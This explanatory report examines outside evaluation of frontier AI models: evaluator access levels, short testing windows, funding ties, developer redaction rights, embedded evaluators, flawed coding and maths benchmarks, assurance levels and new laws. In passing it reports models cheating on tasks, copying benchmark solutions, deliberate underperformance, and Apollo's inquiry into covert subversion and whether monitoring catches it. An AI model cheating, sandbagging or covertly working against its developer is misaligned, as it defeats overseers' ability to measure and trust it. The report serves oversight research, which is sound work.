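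A number can suggest more knowledge than the evaluators have. The IPCC and US intelligence agencies deal with this by rating their confidence in the evidence separately from the probability, and the US rules forbid analysts from putting the two in the same sentence. AI evaluators could do the same by writing, "We put the chance that Larch can take over a defended company network at 5% to 15%. Our confidence in this range is low, because we tested only one network and had no access to the model without its refusals." The reasons given for the low confidence also show readers what would narrow the range.

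## Terms of access, payment and publication

Many of the gaps that evaluators have to admit in their findings come from terms they agreed to with the developer before testing. These terms cover what the evaluators will examine, how much of the model they can see, how long they have, who pays, and what the developer may remove from the report. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required developers to use outside evaluators, so an evaluator that rejects a developer's terms may get no access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said in the same report that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

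### Who chooses the question

The developer usually decides when to bring in an outside evaluator and how deep the work should go. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member companies, lists three jobs, of which the evaluator does one or more. The evaluator can confirm the developer's own work by repeating tests, reviewing methods, or checking the argument from the results to a conclusion about safety. It can test how robust the conclusion is, using methods it chooses itself. It can also supplement the developer's staff, for example by designing a test in a field where the developer has few experts.

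These jobs support different claims. Repeating a test can show that the developer reported its score correctly, but not that the test measures the danger. A review of methods can show that a test is too easy, but it won't catch mistakes in how the test was run. An evaluator with its own methods has the best chance of finding a capability the developer never thought to test for.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any capability threshold, and that models near or past one might also need independent methods. This saves effort, but the developer judges how far away the threshold is. A developer that underestimates its model will tend to order too light a check when a thorough one would be most useful.

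A narrow scope does little harm if readers know about it. METR evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, METR states in its summary that it did not assess the model's alignment. Someone who hears only that METR evaluated the model before its release would probably assume that the evaluation covered alignment.

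### Three levels of access

Evaluators and developers have lacked a common way to describe access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that separates access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its output, sometimes including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings and some control over them. White-box access adds a full view of the model's activations (its internal numerical state as it processes a prompt) and gradients (which show how changes to the model would alter its output). Charnock and colleagues build three access levels (AL1 to AL3) from these, each including everything in the level before it.

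| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with the chain of thought, earlier checkpoints, a version without trained refusals, and safety filters that evaluators can switch off | Adds further training on the evaluator's data, and the probability of each token | Adds activations, gradients and custom training methods |
| Information | System prompt, tools, outline of the training data, details of safeguards, and the developer's statements about its own tests | Adds settings used in the released product and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, scaffold designs, and full internal reports and transcripts |
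| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues say that AL1 can provide no more than basic assurance, because evaluators who can only send prompts cover a tiny part of what a model might do. The token probabilities in AL2 help with this. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the answer is short, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate the 0.1% directly. This is much less useful for a long hacking task, which a model could complete in countless ways.

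Further training helps evaluators most in interpreting failures, because if a model still fails after they train it for the task, poor elicitation is a less likely explanation. White-box access may also reveal deliberate underperformance. Researchers have found it useful for this on openly available models, but as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried using it this way on a model with private weights.

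Without access to internal information, evaluators have to rely on the developer's word. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This is better than no statement, since a false one could embarrass OpenAI later, but METR could report only that OpenAI had said so. An evaluator with the full internal reports could check the claim itself and also assess the quality of the developer's tests.

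More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. Evaluators who have the whole training data set may still be unable to find a hidden behaviour through prompts, and they could not read most of the data in a week. Reporting a single access level can therefore mislead readers. An evaluator with AL2 access to the model for only four days has less than AL1 access overall, so it should report model access, information and time separately.

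The levels are an interpretation of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it exactly. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), developers of models that could pose systemic risks are also expected under the code to give outside evaluators free access. Charnock and colleagues equate AL1 with the code's "best practice" and think developers could already offer AL2. However, they worked from public information and acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement.

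On this scale, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had black-box access with a fair amount of information. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire. With this access, METR could see how the model cheated, but could not train it to work honestly and then measure it again.

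### Four business days for GPT-6 Astra

Practice falls furthest short of the recommendations in the time evaluators get. The EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

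In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that describes "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. Under the standard, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, this includes the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and known weaknesses. Evaluators should also be able to train the model further if customers can.

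SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, describes how it meets five of its main aims:

- **Sufficient access.** SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and also for one without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, it says so in the public report.
- **Few conflicts of interest.** It accepts no funding that depends on the results, and discloses any funding it does receive.
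- **Control over the analysis.** SecureBio chooses its methods, interprets the evidence and writes the report.
- **Clear methods and results.** It reports the settings, the scores, how long it had, and how any shortage of access or time probably affected its judgement.
- **Protection of sensitive information.** It withholds hazardous biological details and protected intellectual property, but developers cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable.

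SecureBio also has rules that go beyond AEF-1. It keeps some tasks completely private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the rest, because a much lower score on the private tasks would suggest that the others had leaked. Developers see only summary scores, so they cannot train a model to improve on particular questions.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit. SecureBio then received only four business days (six calendar days). NPR found these figures in SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure, where SecureBio also notes that, under the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

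Four days may be enough to run existing automated tests, but Charnock and colleagues write that even with three weeks, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a suitable scaffold, or repeat tests that went wrong. Lack of time therefore weakens the evidence from a model's failures much more than the evidence from its successes. SecureBio could make a strong claim about Astra's capabilities but only a weak one about its limits.

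AEF-1 let readers see how little time SecureBio had, though it didn't get SecureBio more. Readers could not otherwise have known this, because contracts between evaluators and developers are usually private. For the same reason, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which applied the standard to evaluation projects, had to judge their access and independence from outward signs.

Longer evaluations can delay a release and occupy the developer's staff. The developer may also change the model during the evaluation, so that the results apply to a version the public never uses. An evaluator could reduce this problem by preparing its tests on an early checkpoint and repeating the most important ones on the final model.

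Evaluators can get more time more easily when their work is not tied to a release, as with METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks.

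### Fees, free access and personal ties

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that it has an incentive to keep its relationship with the companies "cordial" because it gets access to unreleased models and doesn't pay for all its computing power. If a developer withdrew that access, METR could no longer do much of its work.

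METR also has personal ties to AI developers. Its disclosures, reported by NPR, say that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI developers' staff. Some of the people who worked on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with company staff. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that the necessary experts will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

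SecureBio asks for-profit companies to cover its costs on some projects and accepts no money from them on others. Reimbursement gives an evaluator less incentive to avoid offending a client than a profitable contract does, but the incentive remains if the evaluator needs the next project to pay its staff.

These arrangements can influence the judgements around a score, such as whether a failure was the fault of the test, whether to demand another week, and how bluntly to write the conclusion, though they don't change how many attempts a model completes. Evaluators can protect some of these judgements by fixing the scoring rules in advance, but a rule for when to complain about the terms is much harder to write.

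Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. It argues that philanthropy, which has funded such assessments so far, is unpredictable and too small. With a common fund, no single developer could punish a critical evaluator by cancelling its fee, though it could still refuse access. If the forum also decided who received the money, the developers it represents would still collectively choose their evaluators.

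### Who can block or redact a finding

Developers' rights over publication range from commenting on a draft to vetoing some of the conclusions. The table compares four sets of terms from 2026 with SecureBio's general policy.

| Evaluation | What the developer could do | What the evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approve the report, and block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Disclose this right, and freely publish anything that depended only on public information |
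| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Withdraw without public notice, or redact its own non-public information | Publish without the companies' approval, and mention redactions it considered highly relevant |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | Review and edit the summary | Approve the final text |
| METR and Redwood Research's pilot at OpenAI | Redact sensitive information from a broad public summary | Give OpenAI a full private report, but not independently disclose the redactions |
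| SecureBio's policy | Identify confidential business information before publication | State whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it also wrote that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should therefore treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

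A right of this kind weakens reports even when the developer never uses it. Suppose one evaluation in five reaches an alarming conclusion from private information, and developers block half of these conclusions. Out of 100 reports, 10 would contain an alarming conclusion, 10 would have had one blocked, and 80 would never have had one. If a report contained no alarming conclusion, there would be an 11% chance (10 in 90) that the developer had blocked one. If evaluators could say when a developer had blocked something, readers could tell the 10 censored reports from the other 80.

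The problem directly affects METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Those scores were reassuring, but if they had been alarming and still private, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion based on them.

Anthropic shared non-public material for METR's May review of the company's risk report. METR published two versions of the review, each with an appendix explaining the process and the differences between them. Whatever rights Anthropic had, METR was able to publish its finding that the company's evidence was inadequate, and readers could see how the criticism changed between versions.

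The companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the public text, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Until that point, a company could withdraw without any public notice, so readers could not tell whether a fifth company had done so.

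A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft for information and made minor edits in response to their comments. It admits that its need for good working relationships influenced how it designed and applied the process. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

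METR says it left out some claims unflattering to the companies because they were weak, which is normal editing. But it presumably had flattering claims that were just as weak, and it doesn't say it left those out for the same reason. If it held only the unflattering claims to the higher standard, the companies would look slightly better than the evidence justified. METR stands by its conclusions, and because it disclosed the omissions, readers can at least infer the likely direction of any bias.

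The terms of the OpenAI pilot were stricter. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The Straits Times reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. Readers of such a summary can't infer anything from what it leaves out.

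### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to restrict what evaluators see and publish. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test exactly may require secret techniques or infrastructure that a company cannot share securely. Reports can also contain hazardous details, such as how to handle a pathogen or get around a safety filter. The evaluator METR considers it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental disclosures.

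Deeper access carries more risk. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can see token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a Google-supported report from a British security think tank, sets out such risks in a matrix of access types and threat types.

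Other industries let outsiders examine valuable secrets, and AI developers can copy many of their precautions. Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the model's weights on the developer's computers. The developer can limit each account to what its user needs, record what the user does, and close the account automatically when the work ends. It can also vet the evaluator's staff, require them to sign non-disclosure agreements, and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The two researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

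These precautions take staff time, and a company preparing a release may have little to spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, and that both sides use a common standard so they don't have to renegotiate every term.

Developers' concern about secrecy is a good reason to keep weights on the company's computers and to remove technical details from a public report. It doesn't justify giving an evaluator four days instead of 20 with a model it can already use, since the extra days add little that the evaluator could leak. Nor does it justify blocking a conclusion that reveals no secret. A competitor would learn very little from the statement "We think this model crosses the threshold, but we cannot publish all our evidence."

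Regulators may demand more access than independent evaluators can negotiate. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, draft EU rules would give the European Commission's evaluators access to model weights, the computers that run the models, and everything a developer's employees can see.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have begun to offer outsiders similar access voluntarily. An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access close to an employee's, and can watch training, talk to staff and follow up on unexpected findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and evaluator agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection for the evaluator. It warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment. It also suggests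 rotating evaluators, because those who work beside a company's employees for years may come to share their assumptions.

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture was the first of this kind. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. It has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

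The main objection is that Accenture already had other business with Anthropic. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. When NPR asked about the potential conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it.

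The objection seems right. A firm that earns money when companies adopt Claude could lose business if its report made Claude look unsafe, even if its fee for the evaluation were guaranteed. Giving the work to Faculty separates the evaluators from the sales staff, but both belong to the same parent company. Accenture's findings may still be right, but a reassuring one will persuade sceptics less than the same finding from an evaluator with no stake in Claude's adoption, so Anthropic gets less credibility for its money.

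By mid-October, Anthropic had also given METR employee-level access. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag mostly welcomed this. John Strand, who owns a security testing company, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it was better than nothing, but wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have resident teams of examiners, rotating staff, and decades of established procedure. He expected six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents and to leave some unread.

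A rough calculation supports him. Suppose ten of a developer's many thousands of incident records reveal a serious problem. A team that reads a random 5% of the records has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. If it reads a random 30%, the chance is about 3%. A skilled team would do better by choosing which records to read, but it would then depend on the developer's labels and search tools to find the important ones.

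Krell's objection applies most strongly to a claim that the company as a whole is safe. A small team can still prove that a problem exists, and it can answer a specific question well, as METR did when it assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Access let METR learn far more than it could have from outside, but Anthropic's redactions left readers to take much of the conclusion on trust.

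OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models' internal workings. As of January, nobody had tried this kind of white-box work on a private model, so this would be an early example. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded subversion (covertly working against the developer's intentions), whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

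Six people can't read everything that OpenAI's models have done inside the company, so they can't check directly that no model has attempted subversion. They will need evidence that OpenAI's monitoring would have caught an attempt, because otherwise a lack of alerts means very little, however long the team stays.

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also lets it withhold confirmation of awkward facts. Apollo can tell readers when that happens and how it limits the findings.

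Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access, like Anthropic's, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI instead offers some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The difference matters most when evaluators find something unexpected. An employee could look into it right away, but an evaluator limited to agreed resources may first have to ask the company for more.

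## How evaluators' work is checked

Close access to a company helps an evaluator learn more, but it makes readers more dependent on that evaluator because few other people can see the same evidence. Even careful evaluators make mistakes. In March 2026, METR cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20% after it found an error in its statistics. Other people can check an evaluation in several ways, and each catches different errors.

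| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing code and transcripts | Scoring bugs, cheating, leaked answers, unreported help | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| A second body repeats the test | Undisclosed settings, lucky results, false reporting | Faults in the tasks, which affect both bodies |
| Audit of test items | Wrong answer keys, unfair scoring, vague instructions | Weak elicitation |
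| Comparison with later real-world use | A test that doesn't predict real performance | Harms that are rare or secret |
| Peer review | Faulty reasoning, unstated assumptions | Data that the evaluator left out |
| Accreditation of the evaluator | Unqualified staff, conflicts of interest, poor records | A mistake in a particular finding |

METR's reviews of developers' risk reports work much like peer review, and in one of them METR caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer. Comparing scores with real use is the most direct way to check what they mean, but for the worst dangers this would require waiting for an attack. Evaluators can only compare scores with performance on harmless work, such as ordinary programming, and hope that the gap between the two is similar for dangerous tasks.

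If any check finds an error, the evaluator has to publish a correction that lists the earlier results the error affects. In 2026, audits of test items led to corrections or retractions for three of the best-known benchmarks.

### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in open-source software. A model writes a fix, and hidden automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and OpenAI dropped the ones they found faulty. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limits or faults in the problems explained the slow progress.

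OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail missing from the instructions. One test, for instance, required a particular function name, so it rejected any correct fix with a different one.

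If nobody could honestly solve those 82 problems, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models were close to that. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the instructions did not mention, and in the transcript the model recalled that setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from at least some problems, so they had probably seen those problems in training.

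OpenAI looked only at problems its model tended to fail, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient let wrong answers pass, so most of them would be among the 362 problems the engineers did not examine. OpenAI was also auditing a benchmark that it had curated itself and that customers use to compare its models with its rivals'. An outside post on LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, agrees that many of the problems are broken and points out that others had already documented this.

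The post mainly criticized OpenAI's advice to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its author had used Claude to help audit 100 random problems from the new set and published the results a day after OpenAI's announcement. Many of the tests barely checked the feature they were supposed to check. In one problem, users had to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another problem's tests required a program to report that the number 3 was in a list that did not contain it. A commenter later audited the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable, and reported this to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

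OpenAI reached a similar conclusion months later. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents then reviewed the flagged problems, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem, separately from the agents, and their reviews found 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public problems were broken and retracted its advice.

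The engineers did not search the other 445 problems, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI calls the agents' labelling "conservative" because the agents found fewer faults than people did. This caution applies to claims about the test instead of the model, so it makes the benchmark look more trustworthy than it is.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the problems were sound, so at least 14 points of that score came from broken ones. By the agents' count, more than 7 points did. Lenient tests explain part of this, and copying may explain some of it too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

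These faults also affect research that used the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger token budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. The gain may be small partly because some of the problems are impossible to solve with any budget.

### The correction of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected its own benchmark, FrontierMath. The benchmark consists of original maths problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days. Expert mathematicians checked every problem before Epoch AI used it. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors.

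In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check them. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it released a new version with 135 corrected problems and 12 fewer problems overall, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

Chance in drawing the first sample can't explain the difference. If 42% of the problems had errors, even a sample of 20 would include one or no problems with errors only about once in 3,500 tries. The second reviewers may have counted only the more serious errors, but they probably also missed many. Someone reading another expert's long solution can easily make the same mistake. A strong AI model can solve the problem independently, and if its answer differs, people have a reason to check again. OpenAI likewise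 writes that better models have made benchmark flaws easier to detect.

A wrong answer key usually marks a correct answer wrong, so the old scores were probably too low. One of them was 40.7%, close to the 40% that forecasters had predicted for 2025. Their forecast may therefore have underestimated AI's mathematical ability, even though it nearly matched the score.

Epoch warned readers before it had finished the corrections, and it kept the old version available so that people could compare results. Outsiders can't check most of the corrections, because only 12 problems are public. OpenAI is better able to check them, because it commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see all the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

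The holdout set allows another check. If an OpenAI model did much worse on those 50 problems than on the other 250, the company might have trained it on the ones it could see. But the groups are small, and a gap of up to about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the check could detect blatant training on the answers but probably not a slight advantage.

### Why evaluators rarely repeat each other's tests

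In another example from Epoch, two organisations got different results for the same model. In early 2025, OpenAI announced two FrontierMath scores for o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch reported that its own run scored 11%. Epoch did not know how OpenAI had reached the higher score, but suggested that it might have used more computing power, extra tools, a better scaffold, or the most common of many answers. Epoch's run therefore roughly confirmed the lower score and showed that the higher one depended on resources OpenAI had not explained, so both scores could be correct.

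A second run can also give a different result by chance. If two evaluators each test the same model ten times on a task that it completes 45% of the time, their totals will differ by three or more successes in about 26% of cases. If the true success rates under their set-ups were 30% and 60%, each evaluator would need about 40 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is expensive when each attempt takes the model hours.

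Government institutes that test models together have not always repeated each other's work. When the US and UK institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they ran separate tests to cover more dangers between them, and neither checked the other's scores. In the same year, the international network of institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1, partly to see how small differences in method changed the results. Every institute could run the same system because Meta had published the model's weights.

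Evaluators can't repeat each other's tests on the models that cause the most concern. Developers give only a few organisations access to unreleased models and to versions without trained refusals, often for a few days. The most useful tasks are secret, and the model itself may change before anyone can repeat the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

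Few people have the right skills, and many of them own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that nobody leading an audit own shares in the company under review. If banning recent employees would leave too few experts, they suggest giving those employees narrow technical jobs under an independent leader.

A second body can still repeat parts of a test without the evaluator sharing everything. It could, for example, rescore stored transcripts or run a few secret tasks on the evaluator's own computers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checks that take less work and that an evaluator can do alone. The evaluator should read the test questions where possible, compare automated scores with human judgement on a representative sample, and record every change to the set-up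 with the reason and the effect. Reading the questions would have revealed the registration problem in SWE-bench Pro, though it would probably not reveal an error deep in a mathematical proof.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much checking each audit of an AI developer involved. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to the whole company, unlike the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for tests of a model.

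| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors can catch | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, through prompts, and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to models' workings, internal records, staff from several departments | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
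| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They very roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. AAL-4 is meant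 for cases such as an arms-control-style agreement between the United States and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat.

Recent evaluations do not match the levels exactly. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, less time than a typical AAL-1 audit takes. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which included interviews and confidential records, came closer to AAL-2, but METR could not try the unreleased models. Even a full AAL-2 audit relies on samples. If a developer misreported one of its 20 tests and the auditors repeated five at random, they would have a 25% chance of catching the misreported test.

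A high assurance level also doesn't guarantee a precise measurement, because the levels mainly describe how well an audit can detect a company's mistakes and lies. An AAL-4 audit might prove that a company reported every result honestly, but the estimated time horizon could still be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours because the company had no harder tasks to run. Auditors would need to state the assurance level and the error range separately, much as the IPCC separates its confidence in the evidence from the probability of an outcome.

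The proposal has more than 40 contributors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if the auditing industry grew. This does not make the levels wrong, but people with no stake in the industry should check the cost estimates and the predictions of readiness.

### Lessons from accountants and laboratories

To check the auditors themselves, Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The United States created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

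Financial auditing is a good model for handling secrets and conflicts of interest. Accountants routinely see confidential records, and their rules limit what else they can sell to a client. It is a weaker model for fees. Rules in other fields often treat auditors' independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited six frontier developers for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get about 17% from each, which is over both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit.

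The comparison with financial auditing fails for the measurement. A company's accounts describe a past year under detailed rules and stay accurate if the company later changes, whereas a capability finding concerns what a model could do in set-ups that nobody may have tried. Accountants also have working rules for how large an error must be to matter, but AI evaluators have not agreed on how large a change in a model should invalidate an earlier finding. Brundage and colleagues propose "live" certificates that list the model version and safeguards they depend on and lapse when those change. This would work well for a new version, but an outsider could make a finding obsolete by inventing a better scaffold, without any change at the company.

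Laboratory accreditation comes closer to what evaluators need, because it can test how well a laboratory measures. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends several laboratories identical samples, such as water with a known amount of lead, and compares their answers. A laboratory that gets the wrong answer finds out before it reports wrong results to a client.

Nobody has a reference model with a known level of an ability such as bioweapons design. An organiser could instead train a harmless hidden skill into a model and see which evaluators find it. Anthropic researchers tried something similar in 2025, when they gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to uncover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. Such exercises would be a better basis for accreditation than a list of qualifications, though they would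 not prove that an evaluator could find an ability that nobody had planted.

### What the law requires

By December 2026, a few laws and official agreements covered outside evaluation of frontier AI. They differed in whether they required developers to get an evaluation and whether they set standards for evaluators.

| Measure | Does a developer need an outside evaluation? | Standards for evaluators |
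|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it has signed the code and its model could pose systemic risk, with exceptions | Must be independent and suitably qualified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, an annual audit of compliance from 2028 | Must be independent |
| California SB 813 | No | Criteria for state designation, due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | State registry with rules on independence, transparency and integrity |
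| White House accord | Only by a voluntary pledge | None with legal force |

The EU code, which is voluntary, is the only one of the five that clearly deals with measuring a model's capabilities. A signatory can go without an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter while there are so few evaluators. The International Network notes that the code also requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are sound and apply outside the test.

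California and New York already required large developers to publish information about how they manage risk, and Illinois has now made outside checks compulsory too. Under the law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

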